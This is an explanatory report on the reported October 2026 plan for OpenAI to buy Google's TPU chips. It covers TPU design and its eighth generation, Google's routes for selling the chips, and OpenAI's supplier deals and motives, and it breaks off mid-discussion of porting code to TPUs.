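# Why Google would sell its AI chips to OpenAI: the deal reported in October 2026

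## What was reported in October 2026, and how certain is it?

In late October 2026, two news organisations reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans to buy artificial intelligence (AI) chips from Google. Google designs these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and for years reserved them for its own use. The plan is surprising because the two companies compete directly in search and in AI models, where OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are among the most capable in the world. Neither company has publicly confirmed the plan.

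The Information first reported the plan on 27 October in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, which cites one person familiar with the matter and says that financial terms and other details "couldn't be learned". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), published within a day, also relies on one unnamed person, who asked for anonymity because the discussions are private and said the final terms of any deal are not yet known. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) cites no source of its own for the plan. OpenAI also declined to comment to Reuters, and Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment outside business hours.

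The two newsrooms may have spoken to the same person, and readers can't tell from either article whether they did. If so, the whole account comes from one source, and the second story adds less. Bloomberg did at least some reporting of its own, since its source added a detail about the state of the terms. That makes it fairly likely that OpenAI and Google are discussing a purchase.

In both stories OpenAI "plans" or "intends" to buy, and Bloomberg writes of "any deal", which suggests a negotiation rather than a signed contract. Some retellings made the news sound firmer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a blog post of 29 October on the week's TPU news, writes that OpenAI "said it plans to buy Google's TPUs", but the claim came from an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment.

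### The chips and the companies

A model such as GPT or Gemini is an enormous collection of numbers, and using it means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. An ordinary processor does only a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands. Engineers first designed GPUs to calculate all the points of an image together, and AI developers found that the same ability suited their models. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use. A TPU does the same job, but Google designed it for AI arithmetic from the start.

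Large models need many chips working together, so the connections between them matter a great deal. TPUs exchange data partly over copper wires and partly over optical links, in which tiny mechanical mirrors steer beams of light towards the right servers (Deutscher, 2026, *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*). Google therefore sells a "TPU system", its name for the chips together with the networking, machinery and software that make them work as one. When journalists write that OpenAI will buy "chips", they presumably mean such systems.

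AI companies use these machines for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users, as happens with every ChatGPT reply. During inference, a model "uses its trained knowledge to make predictions or decisions based on new information" (Babu and Cai, 2025, *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says*).

It is unclear from the October reports whether OpenAI wants TPUs for training or inference. Its past use of chips suggests inference, but only weakly. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia for both, and when it recently added chips from another maker, Cerebras, it used them for inference. But OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its most capable models for both training and inference on TPUs,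 Parekh writes.

Nvidia has more at stake than an ordinary supplier. OpenAI is among the largest buyers of its GPUs, and Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, according to Parekh. If OpenAI ordered TPUs, a company that Nvidia helps finance would be paying a rival chip designer.

### Three ways to get TPUs

An outside company can get access to TPUs in three ways, which differ in who owns the hardware, whose building it is in and who pays for it up front.

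The oldest arrangement is renting TPUs through Google's cloud. Google keeps the chips in its own data centres, and the customer pays for time on them. Babu and Cai reported that by mid-2025 this business had helped Google win Apple as a customer, along with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, two AI companies founded by former OpenAI leaders.

In April 2026, Google said it would also sell TPUs directly to a small group of customers, who can run them in their own data centres (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*). A buyer has to provide the building, electricity and staff, but controls the machines for as long as they last.

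A company can also rent TPUs from another provider that has bought them. On the day The Information published its story, Oracle (2026) and Google jointly announced that TPUs would become available in Oracle's cloud. Oracle will start installing them in 2027. Deutscher notes that Google had never before supplied the chips to another hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. Smaller providers such as Fluidstack already run TPUs in their data centres.

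Actual contracts do not always fit these types. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share-offering filing lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, the chip company that designs TPUs with Google. Five-year leases on that scale fall somewhere between renting computer time and owning a computer.

Taken literally, "buy" means that OpenAI would own TPU systems and run them in its own data centres or in space that it controls. There is some reason to read it that way, because The Information wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was "renting" TPUs and in October 2026 that it plans to "buy" them, and the change of verb looks deliberate. But the reports do not settle the question, since none of them gives a location for the chips or names the company that would own them.

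Oracle's announcement adds to the ambiguity. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that Oracle is buying its TPUs for large customers it shares with Google, but nobody has disclosed who those customers are. Oracle is also one of OpenAI's main providers of data centres, and Parekh hints at a connection. If OpenAI is one of the shared customers, Oracle could be the legal owner of chips that OpenAI is said to "buy", and the two pieces of news from 27 October could partly concern the same hardware. This is conjecture, but a total of Google's orders that counts the Oracle and OpenAI purchases separately might count some chips twice.

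### The rental story of June 2025

OpenAI and TPUs had made the news together once before, and OpenAI cut that story down within two days.

In late June 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had recently begun renting TPUs to power ChatGPT and other products, its first meaningful use of non-Nvidia chips. Its source was one person involved in the arrangement. A source close to the matter also told Reuters (Babu and Cai) that the renting had begun. OpenAI reportedly hoped that TPUs would lower the cost of inference. A Google Cloud employee told The Information that Google was not renting its most powerful TPUs to OpenAI, which bears on any later deal.

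Then, on 29 June, an OpenAI spokesperson gave a different account, which Reuters (2025) published the next day. The spokesperson said OpenAI was in early testing with some TPUs and had no plans to deploy them at scale for the time being. Reuters condensed this to "no active plans" to use the chips to power OpenAI's products.

The two accounts are closer than they look. The spokesperson did not deny that OpenAI had access to TPUs, and a company that tests chips in someone else's cloud is renting them. The spokesperson rejected only the idea that TPUs were serving ChatGPT's users in any quantity. Reuters noted that AI developers often test different chips, but that using new hardware at scale can take much longer and requires a different architecture and different software support. Later reporting also fits OpenAI's version better. A year later, in June 2026, Axios described Cerebras as the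 exception to OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia, with no role for Google's chips.

This history should somewhat lower confidence in the newer report. The same publication broke both stories, each time citing one unnamed person, and each time a second newsroom followed with a report citing one unnamed person of its own. The 2025 reports were right that the two companies were in contact but wrong, or at least premature, about the scale. The talks reported in October 2026 could likewise be real but end in a small order or none.

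Two differences count in favour of the newer report. It claims less, describing what OpenAI intends to do rather than what already runs its products. Also, a spokesperson corrected the record over a weekend in 2025, but this time OpenAI declined to comment to two news agencies and seems to have issued no correction in the five weeks after. This silence is only modest evidence, since a company in negotiations would keep quiet whether they were going well or badly.

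A leak could help OpenAI, because a customer known to be shopping elsewhere may get better terms from its usual supplier. Parekh recalls that after the 2025 story, Nvidia "sprang into action" and a new deal between Nvidia and OpenAI followed. Nothing shows that this explains the October 2026 reports, and the motives of the unnamed people are unknown, but the possibility is a reason to wait for a contract before treating the plan as a sale.

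### What the companies have said, and what is missing

The companies have confirmed much of the background to the reported plan. Google says it sells TPU hardware to outside customers, and Google and Oracle have both announced the TPUs for Oracle's cloud. OpenAI has acknowledged testing TPUs in 2025. A week before the October report, it said its frontier models would become available through Google Cloud, so the two competitors were already doing business, with OpenAI as the supplier. These facts make a purchase plausible, but they are not evidence that one has taken place.

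Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an early chance to say more when it published its quarterly results on 28 October. Parekh quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as describing "strong demand for our TPU systems across a wide range of customers". That description would fit whether or not OpenAI had placed an order.

The strongest claim that OpenAI has confirmed the deal comes from the French trade press. LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), dated 2 November, says OpenAI confirmed "à demi-mot" (roughly, by hints) that it will equip its dedicated AI data centres with TPUs. The aim, according to LeMagIT, is to have more computing time to resell online. No such statement from OpenAI has surfaced elsewhere, and "à demi-mot" implies that OpenAI did not say it outright. The closest thing to a public signal from OpenAI is the job advertisement,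 but that doesn't show whether it will buy the chips, since it would need engineers to make its models run well on TPUs even if it rented them. LeMagIT's wording is best read as an interpretation. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the deal or published any terms.

Nobody has published a price, the number of chips, or the electrical power they would draw, which the industry often uses to measure computing capacity. The words "plans to buy" could therefore describe anything from a trial order to a commitment worth tens of billions of dollars.

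The chip generation is also unknown, and it matters because Google reportedly kept its best TPUs from OpenAI in 2025. Oracle is to receive the eighth generation, which has one version for training (the 8t) and another for inference (the 8i), according to Parekh. Whether Google would offer OpenAI both of these versions would be a strong sign of how far it is willing to equip a competitor.

There is at least some indirect evidence about the delivery date. Reuters reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said the company expects to record a small percentage of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements by the end of 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. Oracle's first TPUs are also due in 2027. OpenAI's order was still under discussion in late October 2026, so Google is unlikely to fill it ahead of orders from customers who signed earlier. If OpenAI does buy TPUs, it will probably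 not run much on them until well into 2027.

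## How did Google come to sell chips it once kept for itself?

Google started using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015. The first designs met internal needs, including voice recognition and language translation, according to Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). Outsiders had no access until 2018, when Google began renting TPUs through its cloud. By 2025, before it offered TPUs for sale, Google was also placing some in the data centres of smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack.

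Direct sales followed in 2026. On 29 April, Sundar Pichai said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google would start delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". Trading firms had asked for this, and so, in certain cases, had frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable models. An analyst asked how Google would price the chips, given the high return it earns by keeping them and renting them out for years. Pichai gave no prices, but said that Google was "opportunistic" about hardware sales and that much of the business would still be computing sold through the cloud.

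Pichai did not say who the first buyers were. He named Thinking Machines Lab (an AI developer), Hudson River Trading and Boston Dynamics as TPU customers, but all of them may rent the chips rather than buy them. Google recorded its first revenue from selling the hardware in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026).

By the autumn Google was treating hardware sales as a regular line of business. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, doesn't usually speak on Alphabet's earnings calls, but he joined the one on 28 October and spent most of his time on TPUs (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Kurian counted more than 100 "significant" TPU customers. Twelve days later Vahdat put the number at "nearly 100", so the count is evidently approximate. It also includes every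 kind of TPU customer, probably only a minority of whom own any hardware.

### What a buyer gets

Kurian told investors that Google sells "much more than just a chip" with a TPU system. The claim is partly a sales pitch, but a single TPU would be of little use to a company like OpenAI.

The chip does its arithmetic in a grid of thousands of small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers call this a systolic array, because data pulse through it as blood pulses from the heart. To multiply a list of inputs by a table of the model's own numbers, called weights, the chip in a common version of the design first loads one weight into each unit. The inputs then enter at one edge and move across the grid step by step. At each step, a unit multiplies the input it has just received by its weight, adds the product to the total from the unit above,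 and passes the input across and the new total down. The finished totals come out at the bottom.

The chip saves time and energy because it rarely has to fetch numbers from memory, which takes far more of both than multiplying them. A grid of 100 by 100 units would do 10,000 multiplications per step while taking in only 100 new inputs. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes the grid as a way to read data once and then keep them flowing. The newest TPUs can also calculate with coarser, four-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. This doubles the grid's speed, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* by two Google employees, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026).

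A large model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, because they don't fit on the processor itself. The training version of the newest TPU has 216 gigabytes of this memory and can read 6,528 gigabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about a thirtieth of a second. This limits how fast a model can answer, because the chip has to reread the weights in use for every new piece of text the model produces.

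The biggest models run on thousands of linked chips. Ordinary optical networks convert light into electricity and back, but Google's mirror switches skip that step, which saves power, as Deutscher explains. The switches can also route traffic around broken hardware without anyone touching a cable, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. When a job runs on that many chips for weeks, some will fail, and every restart wastes time on all the others. Google aims for its training systems to spend over 97% of their time on useful work.

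Developers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a Google compiler called XLA translates that code into instructions for the chips. XLA also handles the layout of the network, so code written for the previous TPU generation will run on the new one, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. Google's own researchers mostly use JAX. Most developers elsewhere use PyTorch, and Google's native support for it was still only a preview in April 2026, so the hardware was ready for outside buyers somewhat earlier than the software.

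### Two chips in the eighth generation

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs on 22 April 2026, a week before Pichai's remarks about direct sales. For the first time it introduced two designs at once, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi give the main specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training large models | Running models, and the later stages of training |
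| Peak speed with four-bit numbers (million billion operations per second) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one pod (a tightly linked group) | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active |

The 8i is about a fifth slower at arithmetic than the 8t, but it has about a third more memory, and that memory is about a third faster. At peak speeds, the 8t can do roughly 1,900 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the 8i can do roughly 1,200.

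Training and inference need different balances of arithmetic and memory. In training, the chip processes large batches of text together and can use each weight many times once it has read it, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In inference, a model writes its answer one piece at a time. For each piece, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored record of the conversation so far, and its arithmetic units are often idle until the data arrive. Google therefore gave the 8i three times as much memory on the processor itself as the 8t, so that the record of the conversation could stay there.

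The two designs also connect their chips differently. The 8t uses a three-dimensional grid in which each chip has direct links to its neighbours and each row closes into a ring. This suits training, where most messages go to a neighbour. But many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on any chip. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway round each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. For the 8i, Google devised a layout called Boardfly. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups directly to one another. No message needs more than seven hops, and Google reports delays up to 50% shorter for work with a lot of communication.

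Hardware takes years to develop, so Google had to decide on separate chips for training and inference well before the demand arrived. Vahdat writes that the company foresaw several years ago that customers would need much more inference. Google then concluded that separate chips were worthwhile as the use of AI agents grew. Agents carry out long tasks in many steps, and small delays add up when they wait for one another. Both chips can do either job, so even if OpenAI bought only the 8i, it could use it for some training.

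Google says the 8t offers up to 2.7 times as much training performance per dollar as Ironwood, the seventh generation, and that the 8i offers up to 80% more inference per dollar. These are Google's own best-case figures, and they compare its new chips only with an older Google chip. The headline speed of an 8t pod also overstates the gain over Ironwood, because it counts four-bit operations, a mode that Google introduced with the 8t and that doubles the speed of the grid. That speed is 121 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), nearly three times the 42.5 of an Ironwood pod. If both pods used the same kind of numbers, the gain would probably be closer to 1.4 times.

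Google's eighth-generation chips individually still trail Nvidia's and AMD's on raw specifications, according to Tom's Hardware. Google's case for them rests more on cost, power use and the number of chips that can work together. Google says it can link more than 134,000 of its 8t chips in one network and, with its own software, spread a single training job over more than a million.

The new chips have been slow to reach ordinary customers. In April, Google promised general availability later in the year. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed both chips as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU any cloud customer could rent. By then Google had announced two more versions. The 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory speed of the 8i. The 8tx is for confidential inference, and Google aims it at governments and regulated companies that run proprietary models on sensitive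 data.

### Who makes the chips

Google designs TPUs but does not manufacture them. A development partner helps turn its plans into a detailed layout that a factory can produce. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom was the only such partner from 2015 until December 2025, when the Taiwanese company MediaTek joined the eighth-generation programme. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, Broadcom worked on the 8t, and MediaTek is reportedly taking the lead on the 8i. The article adds that a company with several partners can bargain harder with each.

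Google may soon have a third partner. Hart writes that in August 2026 Google agreed to design custom chips for its TPU systems with the American company Marvell. The agreement included a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, worth up to $12.2 billion. Marvell probably issued the warrant to Google, since suppliers in such deals normally give warrants to their customers, although Hart writes that Google issued it to Marvell.

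The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both eighth-generation chips, using its 3-nanometre family of processes. TSMC also makes Nvidia's leading GPUs, so customers who switch to TPUs still depend on it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which the TPUs also need. Google did not say in its launch announcements which of them supply the new TPUs. Nvidia needs the same kind of memory, and shortages affect both Google's TPU sales and Google's own computing.

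Google also remains an Nvidia customer. On the April call, Pichai described Nvidia's GPUs as a core part of what Google Cloud offers and said Google would be among the first to provide Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin.

### Oracle and Crux AI

Some customers cannot house their own machines, and in 2026 Google arranged two more ways for them to use TPUs. In both, another company buys the chips and rents them out.

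Under the agreement of 27 October, Oracle will offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027 and add capacity over several years. Deutscher reports that Google's copper and optical links will connect the chips to one another, while Oracle's network will connect them to the rest of the data centre. The arrangement should appeal to companies that already keep their records in Oracle's databases, since they could run models on TPUs close to the data. Neither company has disclosed the amount, the price or the TPU models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), so Parekh's statement that Oracle will receive the eighth generation lacks official confirmation. Oracle also plans to install chips from Cerebras and the Jalapeño inference chip that OpenAI designed.

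In May 2026 the investment firm Blackstone announced a joint venture with Google and promised $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs, Campbell writes in *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*. The venture, which Google partly owns, launched in September as Crux AI. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a former Google executive, heads it, and its development chief used to run data-centre infrastructure at Meta, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026). Crux says it is on track to deliver the 500 megawatts in 2027.

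Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's quarterly filing of 28 October lists a $16.8 billion contract with Crux and describes Google's stake in Crux as a minority one. The contract is part of the company's backlog, which is contracted revenue that Alphabet has not yet recorded. Nobody has confirmed that the contract covers exactly the 500 megawatts planned for 2027, but if it does, Crux is paying Google about $34 million per megawatt.

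Blackstone's $5 billion would not pay for a contract of that size, so Crux borrows. Ten banks agreed to lend it $22 billion, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*. At the end of November, Crux was seeking to increase the loan to as much as $29 billion to buy more TPUs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan, so the arrangement depends on Crux finding customers to lease machines it does not yet have. It may have found a large customer in Meta, which was close to leasing about three quarters of the 2027 capacity in early December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, also citing Bloomberg.

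The company that pays Google for a TPU is thus often not the one that uses it:

| Route | Start | Who owns the chips | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 2018 | Google | Customers who rent computing time |
| Direct sale | Announced April 2026 | The customer | The same customer |
| Oracle | 2027 | Oracle, by unofficial accounts | Oracle's cloud customers |
| Crux AI | 2027 | Crux AI, with bank loans | Companies that lease capacity, possibly Meta |

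The difference matters to Google mainly when a buyer gets into trouble. If Oracle's customers lose interest, Oracle is left with the chips, but if Crux's customers do, Google could lose money as a shareholder, along with Blackstone and Crux's lenders.

### The reasons Google gives

Google's main explanation for distributing TPUs more widely is that it can reach more customers. Kurian said on the October call that putting TPU systems in customers' data centres and other third-party facilities broadens Google's "addressable market". He said customers start by renting TPUs in Google's cloud, and some later move on to whole systems of their own. He reported "extraordinary demand" from AI labs, financial firms and other large companies, and expected existing customers to buy more and new ones to join.

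A seller would probably describe its market this way even if it weren't true, but the contracts support Kurian to some extent. Crux's lenders have put up $22 billion because they expect companies to want to rent TPUs, and they would lose money if Kurian were badly wrong. Crux's own involvement is weaker evidence because Google helped create the company.

Pichai gave a second reason in April, saying that outside sales bring economies of scale and help Google pay for the next generation of chips. Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the factory makes a hundred thousand or several million, so each additional sale lowers the design cost per chip. Larger orders also give Google more bargaining power with its suppliers. By this reasoning, Google's own models benefit from the sales because outside customers help pay for the chips those models run on.

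The Oracle agreement came with a further argument, that demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can house. Vahdat had written in April that a shortage of electrical power, as well as of chips, was holding data centres back. A buyer with its own building and electricity removes that obstacle, so Google can sell TPUs that it would have no room to run itself. This probably explains much of the timing, although it helps only if Google can get enough chips made.

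These arguments apply even if the buyer is a rival of Google. Pichai had already mentioned frontier AI labs among the customers who wanted hardware in their own data centres, so a sale to OpenAI would fit a policy Google had announced six months before anyone reported the plan.

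## Why would OpenAI buy chips from a competitor?

OpenAI's interest in the deal is harder to explain than Google's, because OpenAI already has enormous orders with other chip companies. The largest are with Nvidia, which has also invested in OpenAI and agreed to guarantee part of its rent.

### What ties OpenAI to Nvidia

Parekh writes that OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave that figure in an August 2026 essay, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, but he made a weaker claim. He puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute. Nvidia may extend its part in a data centre in Ohio, which would raise the total to about 16 gigawatts. Huang values the "opportunity" at these levels at roughly $600 billion.

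*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) ties the $600 billion to the full 16 gigawatts, and Huang's other figures support that. He expects 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion, which Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* calculates as $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Dividing $600 billion by 16 gigawatts gives $37.5 billion per gigawatt, which is within that range, while dividing it by 12 gives $50 billion, which is above it. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, at 12 gigawatts, are therefore probably closer to $450 billion. Huang doesn't say how much of that is under contract.

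Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is also smaller than it first appeared. Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. More than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned investors in a quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, that there might never be one. Park, writing for the news site Forkast in 2026, puts Nvidia's existing investment at $30 billion. That fits Parekh's "tens of billions", but the same article gives a figure for the Ohio guarantee that turned out to be far too high, so it is not a very reliable source.

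Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it would support the construction of a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which the SoftBank-owned company SB Energy will build and own and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion, a figure from the company's securities filing. Nvidia had reportedly considered about $250 billion. OpenAI receives no money from the guarantee. It pays the rent, and if it defaults, Nvidia makes up the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner can recover by re-letting or selling the site. In return for the guarantee, the site will run only Nvidia's chips.

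### The other suppliers

OpenAI was already spreading its orders among several chip companies in 2025. Nenni reports in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion* that analysts at the bank Citi counted 26 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI had promised that year to deploy with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia's share was then 10 gigawatts, which left about 16 for AMD and Broadcom.

AMD sells GPUs that compete directly with Nvidia's. OpenAI will get some of its AMD GPUs through TensorWave, a small cloud company that runs only AMD hardware and agreed in November 2026 to supply 457 megawatts of capacity for six years. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the first part should be running in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Neither company has given a price. The contracted capacity equals about 4% of OpenAI's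 existing and planned Nvidia capacity.

Cerebras, whose chips OpenAI uses for inference, will reportedly receive more than $20 billion over three years. Parekh also lists Amazon's chips among OpenAI's supplies but gives no figure.

Broadcom, by contrast, is helping OpenAI make its own chip, called Jalapeño, which is only for inference. Richard Ho, who heads OpenAI's chip team, previously worked on Google's TPUs, and Bloomberg reports that other Google veterans also helped create the chip. OpenAI published its first measurements in August 2026, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, claiming faster answers and more work per kilowatt than existing chips. LeMagIT's *Hot Chips 2026 : OpenAI présente son GPU Jalapeño* (2026) reports that it looked better on paper than Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs for inference. But Broadcom and OpenAI had not begun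 mass production by the end of that month, according to Olivier's *OpenAI a désormais sa propre puce pour faire tourner l’IA* (2026), and OpenAI planned to start using the chip only late in 2026. Jalapeño may eventually do much of what OpenAI would want from inference TPUs, but OpenAI probably won't have large numbers of the chips by 2027.

### More capacity, sooner

Bloomberg presents the TPU plan as part of an effort to add processing power quickly, and the delivery dates make that plausible. TPUs could arrive during 2027 if Google can get enough chips made, while the first 800 megawatts in Ohio will probably not come online until 2028.

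TPUs would be of little use to OpenAI without powered data centres to run them in, however, and these may be in short supply. Huang argues that land, power and buildings have become a critical constraint on AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since Nvidia is using its money to secure such sites, but Google has also complained of a shortage of power.

That building can't be the one in Ohio, and many others would also be unsuitable. TPU racks are about three times the standard width, and Google's cooling equipment comes from vendors that had only ever sold to Google, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview with the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Some existing data centres would need structural changes. LeMagIT reported in August that OpenAI's plans for its own data centres had become uncertain.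 OpenAI may therefore be able to add TPUs fastest by getting them already installed, from a company such as Oracle or Crux. That would fit the conjecture that OpenAI is one of the customers Oracle is buying TPUs for.

### Lower cost

The best public estimates of what TPUs would save come from a SemiAnalysis report, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). *TPUv7* estimates that a large customer renting Google's Ironwood TPUs could pay up to about 41% less per chip-hour than for Nvidia's GB300, a leading system at the time. The estimates are based on total cost of ownership, which spreads the cost of the hardware, power, cooling and housing over the hours the hardware runs.

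The value of an hour on a chip also depends on how much of its peak speed the chip reaches on real work. Patel and colleagues assumed that Nvidia's GB300 would reach 30% of its peak in training. They thought Anthropic, the largest outside TPU customer, could get 40% out of Ironwood, which would make each useful calculation about 52% cheaper than on the GB300.

The saving depends heavily on that 40%. Patel and colleagues put the break-even point at 19%, below which Anthropic would do better with Nvidia. A customer that got 30% out of both chips would save about 37%. Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts who know how to get the most from TPUs. OpenAI has Google veterans too, at least on its chip team, but it has much less practice with TPUs and would probably start well short of Anthropic's results.

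The estimates are also a year old, and Google and Nvidia have both announced successors to the chips they compare. SemiAnalysis itself warned that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, could eliminate the TPU's cost advantage, according to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%*. TBPN Digest reports that for inference, TPUs running vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, gave worse value than Nvidia's GPUs in late 2025. Google and Anthropic use their own software, which Patel and colleagues thought did better.

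Lower cost is a plausible motive for OpenAI, but nobody outside the talks can say how much it would save, because neither company has published the price.

### Dependence and bargaining power

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google*, attributes the plan to OpenAI's wish to rely less on Nvidia. The article quotes nobody at OpenAI saying this, but the company's behaviour also suggests it. OpenAI has gone to AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and Broadcom within a short time, and if it wanted only capacity, it could have placed more of those orders with Nvidia. A second or third kind of chip protects OpenAI if one design is late or defective, but not if there is a shortage at TSMC.

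Having alternatives should also improve the terms OpenAI gets from Nvidia. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues claimed that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet without deploying a single TPU. The Decoder retold it as a discount OpenAI had negotiated by threatening to switch.

The SemiAnalysis article argues that Nvidia prefers investing in its big customers to cutting prices, which would reduce its profit margins and frighten its shareholders. The article doesn't describe a discount, and the 30% seems to come from treating the investment as money off. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested $100 billion against 10 gigawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That is 29% of the price if a gigawatt of Nvidia equipment costs $35 billion, the lower end of Futurum's range, and 21% at the upper end. This calculation is a reconstruction, but 29% is close enough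 to 30% to suggest how SemiAnalysis arrived at its figure.

If so, the claim is much too strong. Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares for its money, so the investment would not have lowered the price of its chips. OpenAI saves only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares or that other investors would have demanded better terms. Kress said only days later that the agreement remained unsigned, so OpenAI did not yet have the money. The agreement also concerned future purchases, so it could not have cut the cost of the GPUs OpenAI was already using. By the same method, the $30 billion that Park reports would be worth about 7% of the roughly $450 billion in existing and planned commitments.

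It is also unclear how much TPUs contributed. AMD was also courting OpenAI that autumn, and its offer was closer to a real discount. OpenAI earns warrants for AMD shares when it buys AMD's chips, and purchases by partners such as Oracle count too. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Doug O'Laughlin* (2025) puts the exchange at roughly $20 billion of equity for $40 billion of chips. AMD gives OpenAI its own shares, whereas Nvidia would have received shares in OpenAI for its investment.

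So OpenAI does seem able to play chip companies off against one another, even if the 30% figure is not good evidence of it. The Ohio deal also suggests this, because Nvidia took on a risk of up to $105 billion partly to keep other chips out of the site. It would hardly have needed to do that if OpenAI had no other potential suppliers.

If bargaining were OpenAI's main motive, it would need only enough TPUs to make the threat credible.

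### Moving a model to TPUs

OpenAI can credibly threaten to switch only if its models can run well on TPUs, and getting them to do so takes considerable work. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through its CUDA software, and over the years they have built a lot of tools and ready-made routines for it. Much of OpenAI's code presumably depends on these.

The work starts with the framework the model is written in. JAX has long run well on TPUs, but PyTorch was more awkward. On a GPU, PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which makes errors easy to locate. The older TPU version recorded a series of operations, then passed them together to Google's XLA compiler. Google's newer native version is meant to behave as PyTorch does on GPUs, and Google is building it mainly for Meta, according to Patel and colleagues.

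XLA then produces code that works on the chip but isn't always fast, so engineers hand-write low-level routines, called kernels, for the operations that take up most of the running time. OpenAI's GPU kernels won't run on TPUs, so it would have to rewrite them, probably in Pallas, Google's language for writing kernels.

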